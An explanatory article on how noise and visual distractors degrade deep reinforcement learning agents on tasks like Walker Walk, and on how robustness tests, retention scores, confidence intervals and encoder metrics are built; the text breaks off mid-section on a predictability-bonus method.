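# How noise in states and images degrades deep reinforcement learning agents, and how the loss is measured

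## What does it mean for a trained agent to be robust to noise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Researchers use this method to train controllers for games, simulated bodies and robots, and much of this training happens in simulation, where every reading is exact. Outside a simulator, sensors are imprecise, the light changes and people walk past the camera. Roughly speaking, an agent is robust to noise if it still does its task when such disturbances affect its input. This definition doesn't specify whether the disturbances destroy information the agent needs or only add irrelevant detail, or whether the agent encountered them during training.

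### Learning to walk

Walker Walk is a typical training task. It simulates a two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane and has a state of 18 numbers for positions and velocities. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, by default a list of 24 numbers computed from the state. It then outputs an action, which is six numbers between -1 and 1 that drive the joints. The simulator computes the body's next state and a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when the torso is upright and high enough off the ground and the body is moving forward at the right speed. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward over one episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return lies between 0 and 1,000.

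The task belongs to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of benchmark tasks built on the MuJoCo physics simulator (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018, *DeepMind Control Suite*). Other tasks include swinging up a pole on a cart and catching a ball in a cup. Rewards are close to 1 at or near the goal of each task, so an agent that scores 900 has spent most of the episode doing roughly what the task requires. A perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach, but *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) counts any return below 800 as clearly short of the best possible. The suite is still in use. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested their method on a version with added visual clutter in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*.

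Each task comes in two forms. A state-based agent receives the list of numbers, and in nearly every task a single such observation is enough to work out the full state. A pixel-based agent receives camera images, usually several consecutive frames at once, because a still image shows where a leg is but not how fast it is swinging. Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, describe the common design, in which an encoder, here a convolutional network, compresses the frames into a short vector that the rest of the agent treats as if it were the state. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that the original suite's camera, lighting and background stay fixed, so every change in the image comes from a change in something relevant to the task. An encoder trained on the original suite therefore doesn't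 have to learn to ignore irrelevant changes.

Both kinds of agent are usually trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. The actor is the policy network, which takes in an observation and outputs a probability distribution over actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. Training shifts the actor towards actions with high estimated reward, with a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random so that the agent continues to explore.

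### Noise that destroys information

Suppose that every reading of the walker's state picks up a random error:

oₜ = sₜ + εₜ, where εₜ ~ N(0, σ²I)

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) writes sensor noise as oₜ = sₜ + εₜ, where oₜ is the observation at time t, sₜ is the true state, and εₜ is a fresh draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ. This is corrupting noise, because the observation no longer determines the state. If the torso leans one degree forward and σ is two degrees, the sensor could easily read one degree backward, since errors of two degrees or more occur in about a third of readings. No function of that one reading can recover the true lean.

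The noise turns the task into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next, and the agent has access to that state. In a POMDP, the agent has only observations that give partial information about the state. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) explains that an agent must generally use its whole history of observations and actions to act optimally in a POMDP. History helps because the agent can combine several noisy readings into a better estimate. If an angle stays still, for example, the average of 25 independent readings has a fifth of the error of a single one.

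The walker does not stay still, so the averaging has to allow for its motion. McAllister and Rasmussen do this with a filter, which predicts the present state from the previous estimate and the last action, then mixes the prediction with the new reading. For a single quantity the mixing rule is

estimate = (σ² × prediction + V × reading) / (σ² + V)

where V is the variance of the prediction's error. A noisy sensor has a large σ², so the estimate stays close to the prediction; a precise sensor pulls it towards the reading. The variance left over is σ²V / (σ² + V), which is smaller than either σ² or V but never zero. Memory reduces the damage and does not remove it.

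Standard SAC keeps no running estimate of this kind. *PriPG-RL* (2026) describes it as an algorithm designed for full observability, whose critic has to evaluate actions from observations when the state is hidden. In effect, it treats the noisy observation as the true state. This may do little harm when there is little noise. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports that Q-learning, an older method that trains a critic in a similar way, handles small departures from full observability well but loses its guarantee of convergence, and that its estimates oscillate in some simple environments.

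McAllister and Rasmussen use the pole on a cart to explain why larger noise causes trouble. To keep the pole upright, the controller must react strongly to a slight tilt, but a strong reaction also amplifies any error in the measured angle. If the controller pushes with a force of k times the measured angle, an error of ε changes the push from k × angle to k × angle + k × ε. With a large k, the second term throws the cart about and soon topples the pole.

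### Clutter that leaves the information intact

Now suppose that the readings are exact but something irrelevant comes along with them:

oₜ = (sₜ, ξₜ), where ξₜ₊₁ ~ p(ξₜ₊₁ | ξₜ) and rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ)

The extra variable ξ is a distractor, meaning that it evolves by its own rule whatever action aₜ the agent takes, and the reward rₜ does not depend on it. For a state-based walker, ξ might be 32 additional inputs filled with random numbers. An encoder that dropped those inputs would recover the state exactly, however large the numbers were. The effect of noise therefore can't be judged from its size without knowing which inputs it affects. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the joint readings removes some information about the state, even though a standard deviation of 8 on the additional inputs removes none.

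Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, formalized this situation as the exogenous block Markov decision process. Their example is an agent with a camera that walks along a path beside a pond in a park. Only its position on the path matters, but the camera images also include ducks, swaying trees and changes in the light.

"Exogenous" means that the world splits into a part that the agent's actions affect and a part that runs by itself. In symbols, with a prime for the next time step,

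p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) × p(ξ′ | ξ)

"Block" means that each observation can arise from only one combination of s and ξ. The possible observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each combination, and some function must exist that takes any observation and returns the true s. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) calls that function the oracle encoder. A policy that received its output could act exactly as it would in the clean task, without memory, so a distractor does not lower the best attainable return. Gaussian noise on the state readings breaks the block condition because the noise is unbounded, so any reading could in principle have come from any state.

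Training may not find a perfect encoder even though one exists, because the agent receives observations and rewards but never s itself. Efroni and colleagues show how several earlier methods fail. Some treat everything that looks different as a separate situation. With 100 positions on the path and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, such a method would learn 100,000 situations where 100 would be enough. Others merge positions that the agent needs to distinguish. Ducks are also harder to handle than sensor static because their movements are correlated over time, so a method that learns by predicting its next observation can improve its predictions by tracking them. Freed and colleagues warn of the same problem in driving, where a model trained to reconstruct whole images devotes capacity to the leaves of roadside trees as readily as to the traffic lights.

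The theory of Efroni and colleagues assumes a finite number of task states, and its guarantee of efficient learning also requires nearly deterministic transitions between them. A walker's joint angles vary continuously, so for the Control Suite the model is best used to describe what a distractor is, not to guarantee that an agent will learn to ignore one. Recent work on visual distractors, such as *Segment to Focus* (2026), still starts from this model. *CF-JEPA* (2026) notes that the model's split between task and distractor suits irrelevant background pixels or noise but fails when something blocks the view of the task.

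### Where the common disturbances fall

The dividing question is whether the observation still determines the task state.

| Disturbance | What the agent receives | Is the state still recoverable? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on state readings | s + ε | No | Corrupting noise |
| Irrelevant noisy inputs | s together with random numbers ξ | Yes, by dropping the extra inputs | Distractor |
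| Natural image or video background | The body drawn over a picture or video frame | Yes, while the body stays visible | Distractor |
| Pixel noise behind the body | The body drawn over random pixels | Yes, while the body stays visible | Distractor |
| Pixel noise over the whole image | Every pixel altered, the body's included | Not exactly | Corrupting noise |

Researchers add pixel noise either to the background alone or to the whole image. Luo and colleagues draw fresh Gaussian noise in the background at every step and then draw the robot on top, so the robot itself stays clean. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) combines background and whole-image disturbances by playing a video behind the body and applying Gaussian noise, haze, motion blur and other corruptions to the frames themselves. The loss from whole-image noise probably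 depends on how strong the noise is. Many pixels show each limb, and their errors partly cancel, so mild noise may leave the pose almost fully readable.

Noise can also appear to corrupt the state when no information is lost. In one of their state-based settings, Luo and colleagues join the state and the irrelevant noise into one vector and multiply it by a fixed, invertible matrix, so that every input is a mix of the two. For example, with one state number s and one noise number ξ, the inputs could be o₁ = s + ξ and o₂ = s - ξ. Taken alone, o₁ looks exactly like a corrupted reading of s, but (o₁ + o₂) / 2 = s, so the two inputs together recover the state exactly. The noise is therefore still a distractor, but the encoder has to learn to undo the mixing.

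### Unfamiliar input and tasks never learned

None of this yet involves what the agent met in training. Distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the agent's experience, here between training and testing. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make the idea precise by writing the probability of a single step as a product:

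p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

The factors stand for the starting state, the way observations arise from states, the choice of action, the physics and the reward. A shift changes at least one of them. If s is the body's state, noise or a new background that appears only at test time changes p(o | s) but not the physics or the reward. An icy floor would change p(s′ | s, a). A walker that copes with a strange background may still slip on ice, so Wibowo and colleagues argue that any claim of robustness should name the component that changed.

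Shift and loss of information can occur separately. An agent trained and tested with the same noise in its joint readings lacks information but faces no shift. An agent trained against a plain background and tested with a video background faces a shift, although the image still contains everything it needs. Its encoder was never trained to ignore backgrounds, so it may turn the new image into a vector unlike any the actor received in training.

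A low return alone is therefore not enough to tell why an agent failed. Imagine two walkers that both score 100 with a video playing behind them. The first was trained against a plain background and scores 900 there, so it can walk and fails only on unfamiliar input. The second was trained with videos behind it from the start and never scored above 100, so it never learned to walk. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the gap between training and testing performance as a measure of generalisation. That gap is 800 for the first walker and zero for the second, so the second gets a perfect result on this measure even though it cannot walk.

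The two walkers also need different remedies. The clean-trained walker needs more varied training or an encoder that ignores backgrounds, while the video-trained walker needs a learning method that can separate the body from the clutter. Stone and colleagues therefore run separate experiments for distractions that appear only at test time and distractions present throughout training. When noise corrupts the readings, an agent may already do as well as they allow, in which case more training on those readings won't restore the score of 900.

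## How are robustness tests built and scored?

As the two walkers show, designing a robustness test involves choosing the conditions the agent faces in training as well as in the test. Three arrangements are common, and the same return means something different in each.

### Zero-shot, in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

For zero-shot evaluation, the agent trains on the clean task and is then tested with the disturbance, without further learning. For in-distribution (ID) evaluation, it trains and is tested with noise or distractors from the same source. For out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation, it trains with one set of distractors and is tested with unseen ones of the same kind, such as new videos.

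| Evaluation | In training | In the test | What a low test return shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No disturbance | Disturbance | If the clean return is high, the policy relies on something that the disturbance changed or hid |
| ID | Disturbance | Disturbance from the same source | The agent has not learned the task under this disturbance |
| OOD | One set of distractors | Unseen distractors of the same kind | If the ID return is high, the agent copes only with familiar distractors |

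A zero-shot failure does not show whether the agent could have learned to cope with the noise. If the noise corrupts the readings, a zero-shot test also cannot separate the effect of their unfamiliarity from the effect of the lost information. An ID test removes the unfamiliarity. With a distractor, a low ID return suggests that training failed, but with corrupting noise, part of the loss may be unavoidable.

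An OOD return is hard to interpret without the ID return. An agent that scores 800 with its training videos and 300 with new ones has learned the task but needs familiar backgrounds. If it scored 300 with both, like the walker that never learned to walk, the new videos would not explain the low score. Luo and colleagues say most earlier studies of the methods they compare ran only the OOD test, with greyscale videos, and so confused robustness with generalisation. They ran both tests themselves and report the difference.

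Papers define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. Wibowo and colleagues use it for any mismatch between training and test conditions, which would include a zero-shot test. Studies of visual distractors on the Control Suite often use it for held-out videos.

A held-out test needs many varied backgrounds that researchers can split into training and test sets. In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) used real images and video to supply them. At the time, researchers usually trained and tested agents in the same simulator, and the simulators were simple, with many Atari games having less than 100 kilobytes of source code. In one group of the paper's tasks, the agent uncovers a hidden picture one window at a time and has to name what it shows. These tasks kept the image datasets' own split between training and test pictures, so the agent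 was tested on pictures it had not seen in training.

Zhang and colleagues also used clips of driving cars as backgrounds for Atari games and simulated bodies, but they drew the training and test backgrounds from the same 840 clips, so these video experiments were ID tests by the definitions above. Luo and colleagues took driving clips from the same public dataset, Kinetics, and kept 90 for testing and 817 for training. Each training run sampled only four or five of the 817, so the size of the pool is a poor measure of how much variety one agent sees.

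### Choosing the disturbance

Most tests come with a severity scale. In the Distracting Control Suite of Stone and colleagues, it runs from 0 to 1 for each kind of disturbance. At a camera severity of 0.1, the camera can move up to 9 degrees around the body and be 0.95 to 1.15 times its usual distance away. At 1, it can move up to 90 degrees and be 0.5 to 2.5 times the usual distance away. A colour severity of 0.1 allows each colour channel to shift by up to 0.1. For backgrounds, severity means either the number of videos used or how strongly the video shows through the original background.

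Such a scale ranks tests of one disturbance by severity, but 0.2 on the camera scale is not equivalent to 0.2 on the colour scale. In Stone and colleagues' zero-shot test, the best agents lost half their score at about 0.2 on the camera scale and 0.6 on the colour scale.

Noise levels are easier to interpret in physical units. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers that combine vision and language, adds joint noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 radians, or roughly 0.6, 1.7 and 2.9 degrees. An engineer can compare these values with the error of a real sensor. A single σ for all of a walker's readings doesn't allow that comparison, because the readings have different units and ranges. An error of 0.1 may be large for torso height but trivial for the speed of a swinging leg.

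A disturbance can also stay fixed during an episode or keep changing. In the static version of Stone and colleagues' suite, the simulator picks a camera position, a set of colours and a background frame at the start of each episode and keeps them. In the dynamic version, the camera drifts, the colours shift and the background video plays. A static test probably needs more episodes for a stable average, since one difficult background can lower the score for an entire episode.

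The choice also affects training. Luo and colleagues' image setting keeps one picture behind the body for the whole training run. This gives the agent little more reason to ignore backgrounds than a plain backdrop would, so testing it with new pictures is close to a zero-shot test, even though it counts as OOD.

For sensor noise, the same choice determines whether memory can help. An agent that remembers past readings can average them, which reduces errors that change from reading to reading but not a constant offset, as when an angle sensor reads two degrees too high for the whole episode.

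### How many agents, and how many episodes?

Two training runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce very different agents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists causes including the network's random starting weights, the agent's exploration and the order in which it revisits stored experience. Researchers therefore repeat training with several random seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator. The textbook describes results from a single seed as an anecdote rather than an evaluation.

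With n independent seeds whose final scores have standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is s/√n. If s is 200, the standard error is 89 with five seeds and 58 with twelve. Running more test episodes doesn't make up for having few seeds. Stone and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each of five seeds per task, which measured each agent precisely but still sampled only five training runs. Luo and colleagues used twelve seeds for state-based agents and five for pixel-based ones. In *VIGOR* (2026), Park, Myung and colleagues used ten seeds for their zero-shot tests of agents that plan with a learned world model.

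Researchers usually do few runs because each one takes a lot of computing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that three to ten runs were common. It recommends reporting a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true score in, say, 95% of repeated experiments.

With few seeds, even the interval can mislead. Luo and colleagues trained five pixel-based SAC agents to catch a ball in a cup against the clean background and report a mean return of 795, plus or minus 468. The upper end of that interval is 1,263, but the task's maximum return is 1,000. A symmetric interval suits scores that cluster around their mean, which these probably did not. Some agents may have learned to catch the ball while others hardly did.

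The bootstrap avoids the impossible values. A program draws five scores at random from the five observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes their mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means, which can't extend beyond the observed scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends using the bootstrap by default, and intervals based on Student's t-distribution when the data fit their assumptions. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with only three runs.

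Researchers also have to decide when to take the score. Some papers report the best score an agent reached at any point in training, which is higher than its final score. Agarwal and colleagues found that this difference explained why a method called CURL had appeared better than DER in published results on Atari games. DER was better when both followed the same procedure. In a robustness test, picking the training stage with the highest noisy return would also be a mistake because the agent would then be selected partly for how well it handled the test disturbance. Luo and colleagues average ten evaluations from a fixed window around two million steps.

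### The score of a blind agent

An agent that scores 100 under heavy noise may be extracting a little information from its observations, or none. To find out which, researchers measure how an agent scores without useful observations. Stone and colleagues pointed the camera backwards, so that the images contained nothing relevant to the task, and treated the resulting score as a lower bound. In their harder setting with moving distractions, the ordinary agents scored barely above this bound.

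This floor can be surprisingly high because walking and running are rhythmic, and an open-loop controller, which senses nothing, can still produce a rhythm. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) moved the joints with simple oscillators and got respectable performance in five simulated environments. Deep reinforcement learning agents were more vulnerable to noisy or failed sensors, which can't affect an open-loop controller.

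Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when they replaced the floor under four simulated bodies with driving videos. The agents lost little, and the researchers suspected that the policies ignored the images. They then replaced every observation with pure Gaussian noise, and two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, still learned policies as good as before. The small loss under distraction was therefore not evidence of robustness, because the agents weren't using the images. Zhang and colleagues left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark and recommended the pure-noise test as a check for open-loop policies, which act without using observations. The four bodies came from another collection of MuJoCo tasks, so the result does not carry over directly to the Control Suite, and the score reachable without using the images needs to be measured for each task.

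A blind agent's score also depends on whether it trained without useful images or lost them after training. An agent that trains without them can learn a rhythm of movement that earns some reward, while one that trains with a working camera and then loses it may fall over. Training the agent blind therefore usually gives a higher floor, which makes the comparison more demanding.

### Return, retention and severity curves

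The simplest score is the return under the disturbance. Retention divides it by the clean return. A third option first subtracts the blind agent's score from both:

retention above the floor = (noisy return - floor) / (clean return - floor)

The three can disagree, as an invented example shows. Agents A and B take the same test, and a blind agent scores 100.

| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B |
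|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 900 | 600 |
| Noisy return | 450 | 420 |
| Retention | 50% | 70% |
| Retention above a floor of 100 | 44% | 64% |

A has the higher return under noise, so it is the better choice for someone who needs the task done at that noise level. B has the higher retention, so its performance is less sensitive to the noise. The same data would therefore put A first in a paper that reports only returns and B first in one that reports only retention.

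Like the gap between training and test scores, retention can look good for an agent that never learned the task. A walker that scores 100 with or without noise has 100% retention. Subtracting a floor of 100 from both scores makes its retention 0/0, which is undefined, and that is reasonable for an agent with no skill to retain.

The correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent's return falls from 300 to 200 and another's falls from 900 to 550. The weaker agent has the higher plain retention, at 67% against 61%. Subtracting a floor of 100 from each return puts it behind, at 50% against 56%. The corrected ratio becomes unstable when the clean return is barely above the floor, because a chance difference of a few points can change it greatly. Readers can calculate any of these scores if they have the clean return, the noisy return and the floor.

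Retention also depends on which agent produced the clean return. In a zero-shot test, the same agent produces both the clean and disturbed returns. In an ID test, the clean return usually comes from a different agent, trained without the disturbance, so retention also reflects how much harder the disturbance made learning and how lucky each training run was. *LIBERO-MOR* pairs its disturbed episodes with clean ones. For each model, it uses 13,200 disturbed episodes (40 tasks × 22 disturbances × 3 severities × 5 seed indices) and 200 clean episodes, enough for one per task and seed index.

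If the agent keeps learning after the disturbance begins, a single retention figure is not enough. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate impact separately from an adaptation score, which accounts for how long the agent takes to recover and how much performance it regains.

All of these scores depend on the severity of the noise. In the invented example, A leads B by 300 points without noise and by 30 points with it. Slightly stronger noise might well put B ahead, but a test at a single severity cannot show whether B overtakes A, or at what severity.

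The ranking of two agents can reverse as noise increases. Luo and colleagues compared plain SAC with DeepMDP, which also trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next representation, on a task where a simulated finger spins an object. Both agents trained with 32 irrelevant noisy inputs. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, SAC scored 951 and DeepMDP 862; at 8, SAC scored 226 and DeepMDP 768. Two papers that each tested only one of these noise levels would reach opposite conclusions, even though both measured correctly.

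Averaging over several severities doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which levels the designers included. A plot of return against severity shows the crossing, but its points can mean different things in different tests. In a zero-shot test, every point usually comes from the same agents, whereas Luo and colleagues trained new agents for each severity in their ID test.

### Averages across tasks

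Benchmarks usually combine scores from many tasks and seeds into one number. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a few tasks with extreme scores can dominate the mean, while the median across tasks would stay the same if scores on nearly half the tasks fell to zero. The median also varies a lot from one set of runs to another. They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. They compute its confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which redraws runs separately within each task so that each task keeps the same number of runs.

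The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest and highest quarters of returns, but the lowest quarter may be of most interest for robustness. If eight agents had returns of 0, 0, 800, 800, 800, 800, 900 and 900 under noise, the IQM would be 800 and the mean 625. The IQM describes the typical agent well but does not show that two of the eight collapsed.

Luo and colleagues report means because the interquartile mean (IQM) could leave out tasks that are very easy or very hard. Returns on the Control Suite also share a scale from 0 to 1,000, so no single task can dominate the mean as it can on Atari, where scores have no common ceiling. But the mean can't distinguish eight mediocre agents from four good ones and four failures. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profiles show the difference because they plot the share of runs that score above each threshold.

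The choice of average can change which method ranks higher. Park and colleagues tested two earlier methods, Dr. G and HRSSM, on simulated robot-arm tasks with unfamiliar visual disturbances, and reported both the mean and the interquartile mean (IQM). Dr. G had the higher mean, 54.0 against 45.1, but the lower IQM, 3.6 against 6.2. The 95% intervals do not overlap on either measure, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Dr. G probably scored well in a minority of cases and close to zero in most of the others.

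Large benchmarks also increase the chance of finding false differences between methods. Luo and colleagues' study covers 370 combinations of task and noise. Someone who compared two equally good methods on all of them, with a 5% chance of a false difference each time, would probably find about 18 false differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests corrections such as Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons.

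### Measuring the encoder directly

An agent can earn a low return because its encoder let the distractor through or because its actor chose badly, and the return alone doesn't distinguish the two. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced the denoising factor, which scores only the encoder. It compares distances between the vectors that the encoder produces for pairs of observations.

Each observation that the agent collects during evaluation serves as an anchor. For every anchor, the researchers draw 16 positive examples, which have the same task state but different noise. With a video background, a positive example shows the walker in exactly the same pose in front of another frame. They also draw 16 negative examples, which are other observations from the same agent's experience and usually show a different pose. Pos is the average distance from anchors to their positive examples, and Neg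 is the average distance to their negative examples. The denoising factor is

DF = (Neg - Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If Neg is 2.0 and Pos is 0.5, then DF = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. Here, a change of pose moves the encoder's output four times as far as a change of background alone. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of scale, so an encoder whose distances are all ten times larger gets the same score. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when Pos is zero, which means the background has no effect on the output. An encoder that responded only to the background would score about 0, because the negative examples differ from the anchor in background too. Building the pairs requires control over the true state, so the measure suits simulators better than real robots.

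The score depends on the policy because the agent's behaviour supplies the anchors and the negative examples. If the encoder above belonged to a walker that hardly moves, the walker's poses would all be similar, and Neg might drop to 1.0. With Pos still at 0.5, the denoising factor would fall from 0.6 to 0.33, although the encoder had not changed.

Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can also significantly inflate the score by repeatedly returning to similar states under varying noise, perhaps because the encoder is trained so heavily to ignore noise in those few states. For a fairer comparison, they let a SAC agent collect the data in every case and train a separate encoder on it with each method, so the encoder under test doesn't influence which states the agent visits.

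An agent can have a high denoising factor and still earn a low return. For example, an encoder that recorded only the height of the torso would ignore every background and still separate standing from lying down, so it would score a perfect 1. But no actor could learn a proper gait from its output, which would contain nothing about the legs. Even with a complete representation, the actor may not have learned to use it. An agent can also earn a high return with a lower denoising factor if the encoder passes on some of the background and the actor learns to disregard it.

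## How fast does performance fall when Gaussian noise corrupts the state readings?

Strong reactions amplify errors in the readings, as in the example of the pole on a cart. How fast the return falls therefore depends on the policy as well as on σ. This dependence appears even when the controller has only one number to control.

### A controller simple enough to solve by hand

Let x be a body's distance from its target. At each step the controller makes a correction u, and a random push w moves the body as well:

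x′ = x + u + w, where u = -k(x + ε)

The controller acts on the reading x + ε because it has no access to x itself. The gain k is the share of the measured distance that it tries to remove in one step. The push w has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reading error ε has mean 0 and variance σ². Both are fresh draws at every step. Putting u into the first equation gives

x′ = (1 - k)x - kε + w

These terms are independent, so their variances add. After many steps the variance of x settles at a value V that one more step leaves unchanged:

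V = (1 - k)²V + k²σ² + 1

V = (1 + k²σ²) / (1 - (1 - k)²)

This holds for any gain between 0 and 2. A low V means the body stays near its target, so V can serve as a score where lower is better.

| Reading noise σ | V with k = 1 | V with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.90 |

With clean readings, k = 1 is the best possible gain because it cancels the whole distance at each step and leaves only the latest push. Training on clean readings alone would therefore lead to this gain. But it also passes every reading error on to the body in full. The gentler controller performs 19% worse without noise, equally well near σ = 0.58 and much better at σ = 1. The best gain for a known σ solves σ²k² + k = 1, which gives k = 0.62 at σ = 1 and k = 0.39 at σ = 2.

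The controller tuned on clean readings can thus be the more fragile one. Choosing even a neural network with many thousands of parameters by its clean score carries the same risk. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) compared several algorithms on simulated bodies and found that ranking them by training return led to the wrong choice for noisy or altered tests.

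SAC's bonus for random choices has a weight, called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) trained agents without noise at several temperatures, on a pendulum and a one-legged hopper, then switched off the agents' own randomness and disturbed their actions. Higher temperatures lowered the return but made the agents better at avoiding failure. The experiment disturbed the actions rather than the readings, but an error in a reading also leads to an error in the action. In the controller above, a reading error of ε causes an action error of -kε.

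Real tasks depart from the smooth curve because bodies fall over. Suppose that the body above falls whenever it is more than 4 units from its target, and that k = 1, so its successive positions are independent. It gets through 1,000 steps without a fall in 94% of episodes with clean readings, 71% at σ = 0.5 and under 1% at σ = 1, although the variance of its position only doubles from clean readings to σ = 1. A return can therefore hold up under mild noise and then collapse over a narrow range of σ.

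How much reward an agent loses by falling depends on whether the fall ends the episode. A Control Suite episode continues for its full 1,000 steps, so a fallen walker can in principle get up and earn reward again. Some other benchmarks end the episode when the agent falls, so it loses any reward it could have earned afterwards.

### How much do clean-trained agents lose?

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, ran a zero-shot test on HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner whose returns can go far above 1,000. The agent used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from fresh experience. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate the results:

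| Noise in the test | Return | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | 100% |
| Readings, σ = 0.10 | 901 | 16% |
| Readings, σ = 0.15 | 616 | 11% |
| Actions, σ = 0.10 | 3,790 | 66% |
| Actions, σ = 0.15 | 3,072 | 53% |

With noisy state readings, the agent loses 4,850 points by σ = 0.10 and only 285 more by σ = 0.15, so both test levels lie beyond the steep part of the curve. Finding how much noise the agent can tolerate would require testing lower levels, such as 0.01 and 0.03.

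Wibowo and colleagues warn that noise with the same standard deviation may not be an equally strong disturbance in actions and in readings, so comparing the two at equal standard deviations doesn't show that agents tolerate noisy actions better. For instance, a policy with a gain of 5 would turn a reading error of 0.1 into an action error of 0.5. The cheetah's results are consistent with a policy that reacts sharply to at least some of its readings.

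An earlier study, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022), found a much gentler decline. Its agents learned to balance a pole on a cart without disturbances, and were then tested with disturbances to their readings, their actions or the physics (taps on the top of the pole). Independent Gaussian noise in the readings or actions did fairly little harm over the range tested, while noise in the physics lowered the score steadily. The score divides each episode's return by the number of steps the episode lasted, so an agent that drops the pole early isn't penalised for the steps it missed, which may make some of the declines look milder than they were.

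The effect depended heavily on the shape of the noise. A false reading that lasted two steps hardly affected any agent, even when it was very large, but a sawtooth or triangle wave added to the readings soon brought the score to zero. A slow wave probably acts much like a constant offset, which harms the linear controller more than independent errors of the same typical size. If every reading is off by a constant b, the controller drives the reading to zero instead of the true position, so the body settles on average at -b, whatever the gain. With k = 0.6 and b = 1, the mean squared distance from the target is 1.19 + 1 = 2.19, against 1.62 for independent errors.

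A Gaussian test covers only one kind of sensor error. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) notes that the independent Gaussian noise in its own benchmark tasks leaves out rare but very large errors, errors whose size changes with the situation, and errors correlated over time.

Glossop and colleagues also compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC, with two designed for robustness, RARL and RAP. RARL trains the agent against an adversary that learns to push the body off balance, and RAP uses a population of such adversaries. The robust methods did no better overall. This isn't so surprising for noisy readings, since the adversaries push the body but don't change the sensor readings. But RARL and RAP were still not significantly better than PPO under Gaussian noise in the physics, which is closer to what they trained against.

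That finding no longer holds for the field as a whole. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 disturbances of many kinds. On a normalised scale, the robust methods outscored the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest of four disturbance levels and 5.1 at the strongest. The shrinking lead is hard to interpret because both groups' scores fell, and a given gap means more when fewer points can be earned.

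ATLA-SA-PPO did best under disturbed observations. It gives the policy a memory of past readings, penalizes unstable decisions and trains against an adversary that falsifies the readings. It also did best under disturbed actions, which it was not designed for. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method is meant to handle doesn't fully predict where it will do well.

### Are predictable agents more robust?

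An agent that reacts less to its readings should also react less to their errors. The open-loop oscillators mentioned earlier take this to the extreme. You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, look for a middle way, in which the agent still uses its readings but gets a bonus for behaviour that is easy to predict. Their method, MTC, trains the agent to maximise

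E[Σ rₜ + α C(z₁; a₁; … ; a_T₋₁; z_T)]

Here rₜ is the reward, aₜ the action and zₜ the encoder's representation of the state, while α sets the weight of the bonus. C is the total correlation, which for any n random quantities is

C(x₁; … ; xₙ) = E[log( p(x₁, … , xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)) )]

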